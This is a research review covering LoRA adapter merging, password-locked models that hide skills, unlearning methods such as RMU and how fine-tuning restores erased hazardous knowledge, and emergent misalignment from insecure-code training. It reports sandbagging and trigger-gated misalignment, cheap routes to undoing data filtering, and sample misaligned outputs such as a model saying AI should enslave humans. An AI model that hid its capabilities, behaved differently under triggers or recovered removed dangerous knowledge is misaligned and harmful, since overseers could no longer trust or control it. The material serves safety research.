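Measured interference can come from bad adapters rather than from merging. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters for mathematics, code, medicine and general language tasks into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

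| Adapters in the model | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| All four, added at full strength | 0.603 | 0.445 |
| All four, multiplied by 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.561 |
| All four, multiplied by 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.598 |

Halving the strength of the adapters restored almost all the lost accuracy in mathematics, but not in programming. The recovery in mathematics may be partly due to chance, since weakening the adapters further lowered the score again. The standard error on GSM8K is about 0.013.

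Aharon and colleagues also measured the adapters one at a time. The general language adapter alone lowered the GSM8K score by 5.3 points, and the mathematics adapter, oddly, lowered it by 4.7. The medical adapter raised it by 1.6 points, which is within the noise, and the code adapter lowered it by 2.2 in a later run. Together these effects make a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly the loss from the full-strength merge. Most of the adapters made the model worse at school mathematics on their own, so the merge could have done this damage just by adding up their effects, without the adapters disrupting one another.

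The effects of two adapters do not always add up. In Mistral-7B, one adapter gained 2.9 points and another lost 13.3, but the two together lost only 5.1 points instead of the 10.4 expected from adding their effects.

The researchers first used a different set of four adapters, which they had not checked and which lowered the GSM8K score by 21.7 points. The checked set lowered it by 9.2 points in the same series of runs. Nearly all of the difference came from one adapter that its creator had trained on Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1. An adapter describes a change to particular weights, and much of that change acts as noise when applied to other weights. Adding this adapter to the four good ones lowered the GSM8K score from 0.615 to 0.381. Another rejected adapter had weights so close to zero that it had no effect.

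Such mistakes are common. The researchers sampled 80 public adapters from search results for two base models. Only six matched the intended base and were large enough to have an effect. A short behavioural test would not have caught the Llama 3 adapter, because on ten brief prompts it changed the model's predictions no more than legitimate adapters did. Reports of severe interference between public adapters are therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked each adapter's base model and tested each adapter alone.

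### Which adapters survive a merge

In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) asked why some adapters keep their effect in a merge and others lose it. They trained a separate adapter for each of 824 factual questions that Llama-3.2-3B had answered wrongly, using Wikipedia text about the subject. In 639 cases the model then gave the right answer. They merged each of these adapters with several random selections of the others and counted how often the model still answered correctly.

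The size of an adapter's weights barely predicted survival, with a rank correlation of 0.10. The base model's prior knowledge predicted it better. A correction survived more often if the base model had already given the right answer nearly as much probability as its own wrong one. The most robust adapters also kept their effect when the researchers merged them with fragile ones, so survival depended mainly on the adapter itself rather than on the adapters merged with it.

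The same pattern held for 81 adapters that each solved a whole task almost perfectly. Merging reduced performance less on tasks that the base model already did fairly well. If this holds generally, an adapter that suppresses a behaviour the base model strongly favours should be fragile.

### Reasoning traces that came back

A medical model provides a possible example. Zou (2026), in *When Domain Pretraining Interferes with Instruction Alignment*, trained two adapters separately on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The pretraining adapter learned from 2 gigabytes of medical text, and the instruction adapter learned from 50,000 medical questions with answers. Zou then merged them:

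W = W_base + 0.3 · ΔW_pretraining + 0.7 · ΔW_instruction

With the instruction adapter alone, the model gave short, direct answers. The merged model often wrote out its reasoning first, inside Qwen3's thinking tags, although the reference answers contained no such reasoning. Qwen3 could already reason this way before either adapter was added, and the instruction adapter had suppressed this behavior without removing it from the frozen weights.

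The traces made the answers score much worse on BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference. As Zou gave the pretraining adapter more weight, the score fell from 17.84 to about 4.4. But accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 66.4% with the instruction adapter alone to 69.3% with the pretraining adapter alone. The size of the effect in the merge is unclear, because Zou also reports a BLEU-4 score of 16.38 for the 30/70 mixture, close to the instruction adapter's score.

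In a small safety test, the instruction adapter alone refused none of ten requests about dangerous acts or self-harm, while the merged model refused all ten. Ten requests are too few to establish a rate, but the difference shows that returning reasoning can change more than an answer's format.

The merge weakens the instruction adapter to 70% of its strength and adds the pretraining adapter's changes. Either could be enough to bring the traces back, and testing the instruction adapter alone at 70% would distinguish between these explanations. Zou's measurements of the weights are consistent with both. The pretraining adapter made larger changes than the instruction adapter throughout the network, and the two sets of changes pointed in mostly unrelated directions, though they became more aligned in later layers.

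Zou could also reduce the traces without retraining. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the intervention removes part of the scores that lies along a direction u associated with reasoning:

z′ = z − γ(uᵀz)u

Here z is the list of scores and γ sets the strength. Larger values of γ reduced the traces in several families of models. The intervention acts on the final scores, so it hides the reasoning from the output but leaves the ability in the weights, where another merge could bring it out again.

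### Orthogonal adapters

If adapters clash because they push the network in overlapping directions, making those directions orthogonal seems a natural fix. Separately trained adapters do overlap more than chance would predict. *LILAC* (2026) measured the overlap between image-generation adapters that had each learned a different person's appearance. On a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (complete overlap), they averaged 0.106, compared with 0.020 for random adapters of the same size.

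Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested whether removing the overlap helps. Their method, Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout, lets at most one randomly chosen adapter change each number in a layer's output, so the adapters' contributions have an inner product of exactly zero. They compared this with a plain sum and with ordinary dropout, which blocks the same share of each adapter's output but allows overlaps. Ordinary dropout controls for any damage to the image caused by discarding half of an adapter's output.

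They trained adapters for 30 objects and animals on the image generator SDXL, merged every pair, and produced 1,740 images with each method. Five people judged which images better represented both subjects. The majority preferred the plain sum to orthogonal dropout in 81.3% of cases, and orthogonal dropout to ordinary dropout in only 52.7%, close to a tie. In an automatic comparison, the content of the images was also very similar across all three methods. Making the contributions orthogonal therefore did almost nothing to reduce the mixing of subjects, and the dropout it required made the images worse.

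This experiment tested combining two subjects in one picture, which differs from keeping two skills apart. But orthogonality does not guarantee separation either. Suppose adapter 1 changes only the first number of a layer's output, adapter 2 changes only the second, and both respond to the same inputs. Their contributions are always orthogonal, yet adapter 2 alters the output on every task 1 input. To prevent leakage, adapter 2 must add nothing to the output on those inputs, which is Zhang and Zhou's condition on A₂.

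Some results do favour orthogonality. Liu and colleagues added a fine-tuning penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update to be orthogonal, and it improved several forms of task arithmetic. They argue that tasks stay separate when they use different internal features, and that orthogonal weights result from this rather than directly causing the separation. When two tasks need the same feature, separation is no longer guaranteed. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), which combines adapters trained on different image models, likewise finds that near-orthogonal updates alone do not explain why the adapters don't interfere with one another.

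Aharon and colleagues tried an orthogonal merge on their four checked adapters. It raised the GSM8K score from 0.615 to 0.635, a gain of 2 points, compared with 12 points from replacing the defective adapters.

Some problems remain however the adapters are merged. *MORE* (2026) points out that merged weights apply to every part of an image, so each part receives the features of both subjects. It instead controls which adapter acts on which part. *LILAC* activates at most one adapter at a time, so the adapters' weights cannot interfere with each other, however they were trained.

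### Reading from old adapters without changing them

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, propose to connect adapters in one direction only. Their method, READ, joins the adapters through a small matrix G. With two adapters, the total change to a weight matrix is

ΔW = B₁G₁₁A₁ + B₁G₁₂A₂ + B₂G₂₁A₁ + B₂G₂₂A₂

Setting G₁₁ and G₂₂ to the identity and the other two blocks to zero gives an ordinary merge. G₁₂ would let inputs that the new adapter picks out drive the old adapter's outputs, which Li and colleagues call writing. G₂₁ lets the new adapter use the input directions the old one has learned, which they call reading. READ fixes G₁₂ at zero, freezes the old adapter, and trains only G₂₁ and G₂₂.

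First, it has to put the adapters into a standard form. The product BA stays the same if B is multiplied by an invertible matrix R and A by R's inverse, so two training runs can store the same skill in different numbers. An adapter used alone works equally well in either form, but a connection trained between two adapters depends on the form. Rewriting adapters in equivalent ways changed scores by 2.8 points on average, and the standard form reduced this to 0.7.

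Li and colleagues built 32 sequences of adapters, using two language models, four groups of tasks, two random seeds and two task orders. For each sequence, they compared the final model produced by READ with the best of fourteen other ways to combine the same adapters. READ scored higher in 24 sequences. Its average score across all 32 was 0.774, against 0.702 for the best alternative. All eight losses were small and came on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

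They also tested READ each time a new adapter was added. To pass, it had to meet two conditions. On the new task, it had to close at least half the gap between a simple average of the adapters and a retrained model. The old tasks could lose no more than 2 points on average, and none could lose more than 5. READ passed in 72 of 92 cases. When it failed on BBH, it was usually because it learned too little of the new task, not because it damaged the old ones.

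READ's results are good, but they are weak evidence for the one-way rule. Li and colleagues compared six variants that differed in form (standard or raw) and direction of connection, and the final scores all fell within 0.017 of one another. READ also trains on data from the old tasks every time it adds an adapter, while most rival methods combine finished adapters by a fixed rule. That training may account for much of READ's advantage.

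Nor does the rule keep the old tasks safe by construction, as Li and colleagues suggest. On an old input h₁, the new adapter still adds

B₂(G₂₁A₁ + G₂₂A₂)h₁

to the layer's output. This is Zhang and Zhou's unwanted term again, with an extra part that responds to exactly the input directions adapter 1 uses. The old adapter's own contribution to the layer stays fixed for a given input, but the total does not, and later layers receive the altered result. Training on old data can teach the new adapter to keep this term harmless, but a developer who lacks that data has no such protection. The exact guarantee is still the one that LoRA offered in 2021: removing the new adapter and its connections restores the previous model.

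## Passwords, unlearning and the recovery of hidden skills, 2023 to 2025

Anyone who can remove an adapter can recover the skills it hides. A developer can instead train the restriction into the model's own weights, leaving no separate part to remove. *Password-locked models* (2023), by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed studying this case with models that show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Such models would help test how well capability evaluations work on a model that does less than it can, and how well an organization could conceal its model's capabilities.

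### Hiding a skill behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. Each resulting network has two modes that share every weight. They then tried to restore the skill without the password by fine-tuning on correct answers.

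| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Demonstrations that restored most of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Explaining errors in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Few, but a gap remained |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

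MMLU probably needed more examples because its answers are single letters, which carry less information than a worked solution and are easier to memorize. The gap in explaining errors seems to come from the demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, fine-tuning restored almost the full skill on every task. Answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own accuracy, but not to the level they reached with the password.

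Unlocking also spread between subjects. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one branch or difficulty level of mathematics restored performance on the rest of MATH about as well as a mixed sample did. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one usually restored performance on the other. This held even when each subject had its own password, although the locks were weaker with separate passwords. On MMLU, the spread varied by subject, and demonstrations from a subject outside the lock's training data did little to unlock the model.

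Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own successful attempts. An evaluator can use this method without good demonstrations, as long as they can tell right answers from wrong ones. In one version, each round sampled 640 answers and fine-tuned the model on 64 of the best. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors, but worked much less well in mathematics. Pythia-1B is so bad at MATH that a locked model imitating it hardly ever produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward. When the locked model imitated a source of random tokens, reinforcement learning failed.

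### A small gate over a shared skill

Password-locked models take little training to unlock because fine-tuning leaves most of a pretrained model's abilities unchanged. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that it usually adds a thin layer of new behaviour, which they call a wrapper, over capabilities that stay intact. A few gradient steps on a relevant task then bring the old capability back. On this account, the two modes of a password-locked model share the skill and differ only in a small learned gate that switches it on or off.

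Suppose a model gives its strong answer with probability σ(a + 6p), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, p is 1 if the prompt contains the password and 0 otherwise, and a is −3. The probability is 95% with the password and 5% without it. Raising a to 3 increases the probability without the password to 95%. This requires no new knowledge of programming, and because a is the same for every problem, a demonstration on one problem also unlocks the others. In the one-step formula for leakage, two locked problems have a large inner product because both outputs depend on a.

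A real gate may be spread over many weights, but this picture also explains the failure in mathematics. Rewards can change the gate only if the model sometimes produces a strong answer without the password.

Later experiments unlocked models without any training. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) covers four kinds of lock in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking, which pushes a model's internal states away from their original values. Changing the internal states during a run brought out the hidden capability while the weights stayed fixed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a similar method did as well as fine-tuning across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In models locked by other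 researchers, it recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. These results are consistent with a small gate controlling access to the hidden capability, though the partial recovery in Gemma suggests that some gates are harder to reach than others.

Locks added by fine-tuning may also be unusually weak. Greenblatt and colleagues trained transformers with 18 million parameters to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Some models had the lock from the start of training, while others learned the task first and the lock afterwards. Unlocking the models that had the lock from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still a small number. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals that emerged in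 training.

A designer can also build a gate to resist fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that checks code for security flaws and has a separate classifier and password detector. If a sample looks hard and the password is absent, the model returns a fixed "safe" verdict, whatever the rest of the network computes. Results on ordinary password locks therefore do not apply to every kind of hidden skill.

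### Unlearning with RMU

A password lock keeps the skill on purpose. *Unlearning* tries to erase knowledge from a trained model while leaving everything else intact. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced one of the best-known methods, now called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It needs a forget set, such as papers on dangerous biology, and a retain set, such as ordinary Wikipedia text. Training minimizes

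L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x) is the internal state that text x produces at one layer of the model, and h₀(x) is the same state in the original model. The first term pushes the states for forget text x_f toward a random direction u, and c sets how far. The second term keeps the states for retain text x_r close to their original values, and α sets how strongly. In the first version, which Li and colleagues called CUT, the target was the original state plus a shift from "expert" toward "novice".

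Li and colleagues tested CUT on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In Zephyr-7B, a chat model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A linear probe on the unlearned model's internal states did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated search for adversarial prompts broke the original version of a larger model within 50 steps but failed against the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, although this test used only two questions. They concluded that the method does more than mask the knowledge.

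RMU did well when researchers asked the model questions and when they probed its internal states. But it updates only three layers, leaving most of the weights that held the knowledge unchanged. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that rephrasing questions or adding five worked examples could raise accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on unrelated data almost completely restored performance, though such data is very unlikely to have taught the model the missing facts.

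An unlearned model may work like a password-locked one in reverse, with certain words suppressing its abilities instead of unlocking them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a finding by Dang and colleagues that unlearning can teach a model to treat words from the forget set as a trigger. When these words appear in a harmless question, the model's answer gets worse.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

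Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test for knowledge that remains in the weights after unlearning. They made a model unlearn a list of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them (628 questions per run), and tested it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). Their main model was Llama 3 8B. Some questions asked for the years of twentieth-century events, and others came from MMLU or from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

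The test is informative because the facts are independent. A model can't work out the year of one event from the year of another, so it can't infer the held-out answers from the retraining data. If it recovers those answers after retraining, they must still have been stored in its weights.

Deeb and Roger define the *recovery rate* as the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's other performance by no more than 5%. This held for RMU, for gradient difference (which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set) and for training on wrong answers. On the historical years, retraining still recovered most of the facts after much stronger unlearning with RMU, which had reduced accuracy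 on the retain set to 25%.

The recovery rate makes unlearning look somewhat worse than it is, because it counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. Suppose the original model scores 75% on four-option questions. A model that had lost every fact would still score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 33%. A recovery rate of 88% would correspond to a score of 66%, which is 82% of the original model's margin above chance, so most of the knowledge would still have come back.

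Deeb and Roger checked their reasoning with invented people and random birth years. A model that had never seen the list reached at most 31.2% on the held-out birthdays after retraining, so retraining alone taught it little or nothing about them. To create a case in which the facts had to survive unlearning, they taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays from the list quickly brought it back to 83%.

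In the main test on birthdays, however, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, much lower than on pretrained facts, though it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are less deeply embedded and easier to reverse. Tests that implant invented facts and then unlearn them may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is. The same caution may apply to the invented biographies in El Feghali and colleagues' keyed model.

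The test works for facts but not for skills such as programming, whose parts are not independent. It could also miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because restoring access to one fact would then not restore access to the others.

### Separating recovery from fast relearning

When an unlearned model recovers a subject after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may simply have taught it the subject again. The model still has its general knowledge of biology, so it might pick up the missing material quickly without having stored any of it. If the facts are independent, recovery of facts held out of the fine-tuning rules out this explanation. For a language or a skill, the control is again a model that never learned the subject and gets the same fine-tuning.

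Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the erased data can change the conclusion about whether unlearning worked. *UNO* (2025) makes this comparison for image generators. In models trained on handwritten digits, the erased class came back less than it did in the retrained model, but in models trained on faces, the erased attribute came back more than it did in the retrained model.

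The comparison model, which is trained without the forget set (the examples to be unlearned), also needs checking. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examines TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors that researchers often use to test unlearning. The comparison model still answered a considerable share of the forget set's questions correctly, probably because the remaining examples were so similar. An unlearned model's correct answers to such questions are therefore weak evidence that it retained the knowledge.

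*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a different standard. It counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed, and it classifies RMU as erasing knowledge. That standard suits a model that users can only query, but Doshi and Stickland's results with rephrased questions suggest that RMU does not always meet it. For a model with public weights, the standard leaves out the most important attack, which is changing the weights to recover the knowledge.

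### Models that never learned the subject

*Data filtering* removes a subject from the training data before pretraining, which produces the comparison model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter discarded documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models performed at chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, but their general abilities did not suffer.

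The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the models with safeguards added after training.

A second experiment separates recovery from relearning more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which rapidly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology unchanged. Both kinds of model were trained on the same harmless text, so the text cannot explain the difference. The circuit-broken model had kept knowledge that the filtered model lacked. A filtered model is therefore the natural baseline for judging whether knowledge has been removed, including in models that confine a subject to removable parameters.

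Filtering affects only the knowledge a model stores, so the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked this use, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and information in the prompt.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering means labelling the training data and pretraining again, which is expensive if a developer already has a finished model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another, called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a randomly initialised model to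 copy the oracle in the same way.

All three models now behaved alike, but when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. The new model learned at about the oracle's pace. The same happened in an arithmetic test, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Making a model's outputs match those of a model that never had a skill is therefore not enough to remove the skill.

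The new model resisted relearning because it shared no weights with the bilingual one. *Distillation* trains one model to copy another's outputs, so it does not pass on skills that remain in the teacher's weights but no longer appear in its outputs. Lee and colleagues turned this into a practical method that needs no oracle. They first applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a network with random weights. This network relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

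How much distillation helps depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, a model trained with RMU solved 62% of the problems it should still have been able to solve and 6.8% of those it should not. A model trained with another method, which makes its answers to forbidden questions as uncertain as possible, solved 80% and 1.3%. Distilling the RMU model helped less than distilling this one.

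Starting again from random weights costs a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before distillation:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

The weights θ_suppressed are those of the unlearned model, N is random noise and β sets its scale. The student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model when α = 0 and from random weights when α = β = 1. Larger values of α slowed relearning but lengthened distillation. At its strongest, this method, UNDO, matched the robustness of a filtered model with 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

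These savings come from small models. On Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model from Google, UNDO made knowledge tested by WMDP harder to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%. Other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well on this model. Lee and colleagues think the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

### What filtering costs to reverse

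Work in 2026 has kept filtering as the reference but changed the estimate of how much protection it gives. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more precisely than O'Brien and colleagues by removing individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, this raised the loss on medical text to the level an unfiltered model would reach with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For whole-document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30.

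Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical articles it took to match an unfiltered model. Token filtering required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, but document filtering required only 1.5 times as many. On this measure, the advantage of document filtering over unlearning was far smaller than in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that loss on medical text reflects not only facts but also style and vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly.

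Developers can also make a model more resistant to relearning than filtering alone does. O'Brien and colleagues had tried to increase this resistance by adding false biology to the training data, without clear success. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead pretrained models on filtered data and, every 50 steps, inserted one step that raised the loss on medical documents. They then fine-tuned models with about 1 billion parameters on medical articles until each matched the loss of an unfiltered model.

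| Method | Fine-tuning needed (million tokens) | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining (DETER) | 2.09 | 20.4 |

At 113 million parameters, DETER took about three times as much fine-tuning to undo as token filtering, and this advantage grew with model size. But even 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. On medical questions, the advantage shrank with more fine-tuning, and by the end of the test DETER did no better than token filtering.

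In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filtering would take less than $100 of computing, if the attacker already has suitable data and the skill to use it. They also removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and restoring that performance cost more too. But even in the largest model, fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored the lost performance for about $80. A removed capability can be cheap to restore because a model that already has the general background needs little training to learn a narrow subject.

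Unlearning has improved too, but NPO, which trains a model away from the answers in the forget set, is still fragile. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that three passes of retraining raise an NPO model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 26% to 51%, and that a new method prevents this. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to RMU that leaves accuracy lower after retraining than RMU alone does.

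Methods that make a model resist fine-tuning make relearning speed harder to interpret. A model that learns a subject more slowly than one trained on filtered data might lack the knowledge, or it might have the knowledge and resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger raised this problem in 2024 and applied their held-out-facts test to RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After they tried many learning rates and training lengths, the protected model answered the held-out questions as well as the original model did after fine-tuning.

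## Narrow fine-tuning that changes general behaviour, 2025

Password locks and unlearning target what a model can do. Fine-tuning can also change a model's *dispositions*, or what it tends to do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual expectation that fine-tuning on a narrow task would change how a model performs that task and little else. The wrapper account of fine-tuning also gave no reason to expect changes in unrelated answers. One known exception was that even a small amount of harmless training data could make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

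In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported a much broader change and named it *emergent misalignment*. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the researchers found the actual results highly surprising.

### The insecure-code experiment

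Betley and colleagues collected 6,000 simple requests for Python code and paired each with an answer that contained a security flaw but did not mention it. They fine-tuned several models on these pairs, including GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and gave them prompts unrelated to code, such as a question about what the model would wish for and a user's complaint of being bored. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model said AI should enslave humans and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze.

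A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is fairer because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing which ones drew interesting answers.

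Misalignment rates varied widely among other models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites rates of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the question asked for code. The variety of the data also mattered, since training on 500 distinct examples had little effect.

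Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed aligned, as did models trained on the insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Models trained to accept harmful requests behaved differently from the insecure-code model. Evans (2025), a co-author, explains in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones far more often.

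The educational comparison is the most informative because both models learned to write the same flawed code from identical answers, so the skill alone can't explain the broader change. A well-meaning assistant could have given those answers in the educational setting, but not in the main experiment. Later tests found some misalignment after the educational training too. When Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, worded the test questions like the educational training prompts, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's.

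### Hiding the behaviour behind a trigger

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Like a password lock, the trigger gave each model two modes, and this was the first direct test of whether emergent misalignment stays in one configuration. On the questions they asked, it stayed in the triggered mode. The models were strongly misaligned with the trigger, even on subjects far from code, and behaved normally without it.

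One possible reason is that the training data included good behaviour without the trigger, so the model could learn the contrast. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, left out the good examples. Every training example gave harmful advice in response to a prompt that ended with an instruction to put the answer between "start" and "end" tags. Saxena then asked the original eight questions with and without that instruction.

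| Training data | Model | Misaligned without trigger | Misaligned with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Medical advice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Medical advice | Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Extreme sports | Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Extreme sports | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25% | 8.75% |
| Extreme sports | Gemma 3 12B | 2.5% | 26.25% |
| Financial advice | Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.25% | 40.0% |
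| Financial advice | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.75% | 21.25% |
| Financial advice | Gemma 3 12B | 6.25% | 32.5% |

When Saxena trained on the medical data without a trigger, the misalignment rates were 9.5–23.5%. Adding the trigger therefore removed almost all the misalignment from ordinary use but did not reduce it much elsewhere.

Financial advice leaked far more. In Llama, the rate without the trigger was about two thirds of the rate with it. Saxena attributes this to ideas such as risk and investment, which are part of much of a model's general knowledge and so make bad financial advice hard to isolate. A simpler explanation is that some of these answers may just be the risky advice the model had learned to give, since one of the eight questions asks how to make a quick buck. The small differences in the sports and finance rows mean little, because every rate there is a multiple of 1.25%, which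 suggests about 80 answers per condition.

The trigger still worked when reworded. In Qwen, the effect was weaker, with two paraphrases giving 11.2% and 10.0%, compared with 21.8% for the original wording. In another run, the trigger was an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck", and asking for "it quacks like a duck" worked better. Saxena concludes that the models respond to meaning rather than exact wording. But the paraphrases all kept either the tags or the word "duck", so a model that had tied the behaviour to those few words would have given similar results.

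### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the change in GPT-4o's internal states. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a set of 2.1 million. Each direction, or *feature*, tends to respond to a recognizable theme. They trained the autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they suspected that the relevant concepts had formed before any fine-tuning.

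Researchers gave the same 44 questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and ranked the model's features by how much their average activity had risen. The ranking showed only a correlation, so they tested the top 1,000 features by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's internal states while it writes. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect. Strengthening these features made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening them made the misaligned models give fewer.

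Wang and colleagues called the most powerful feature the "toxic persona" feature because it responded to speech by morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. The change in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the advice and code datasets. The feature also gave early warning of misalignment, becoming more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

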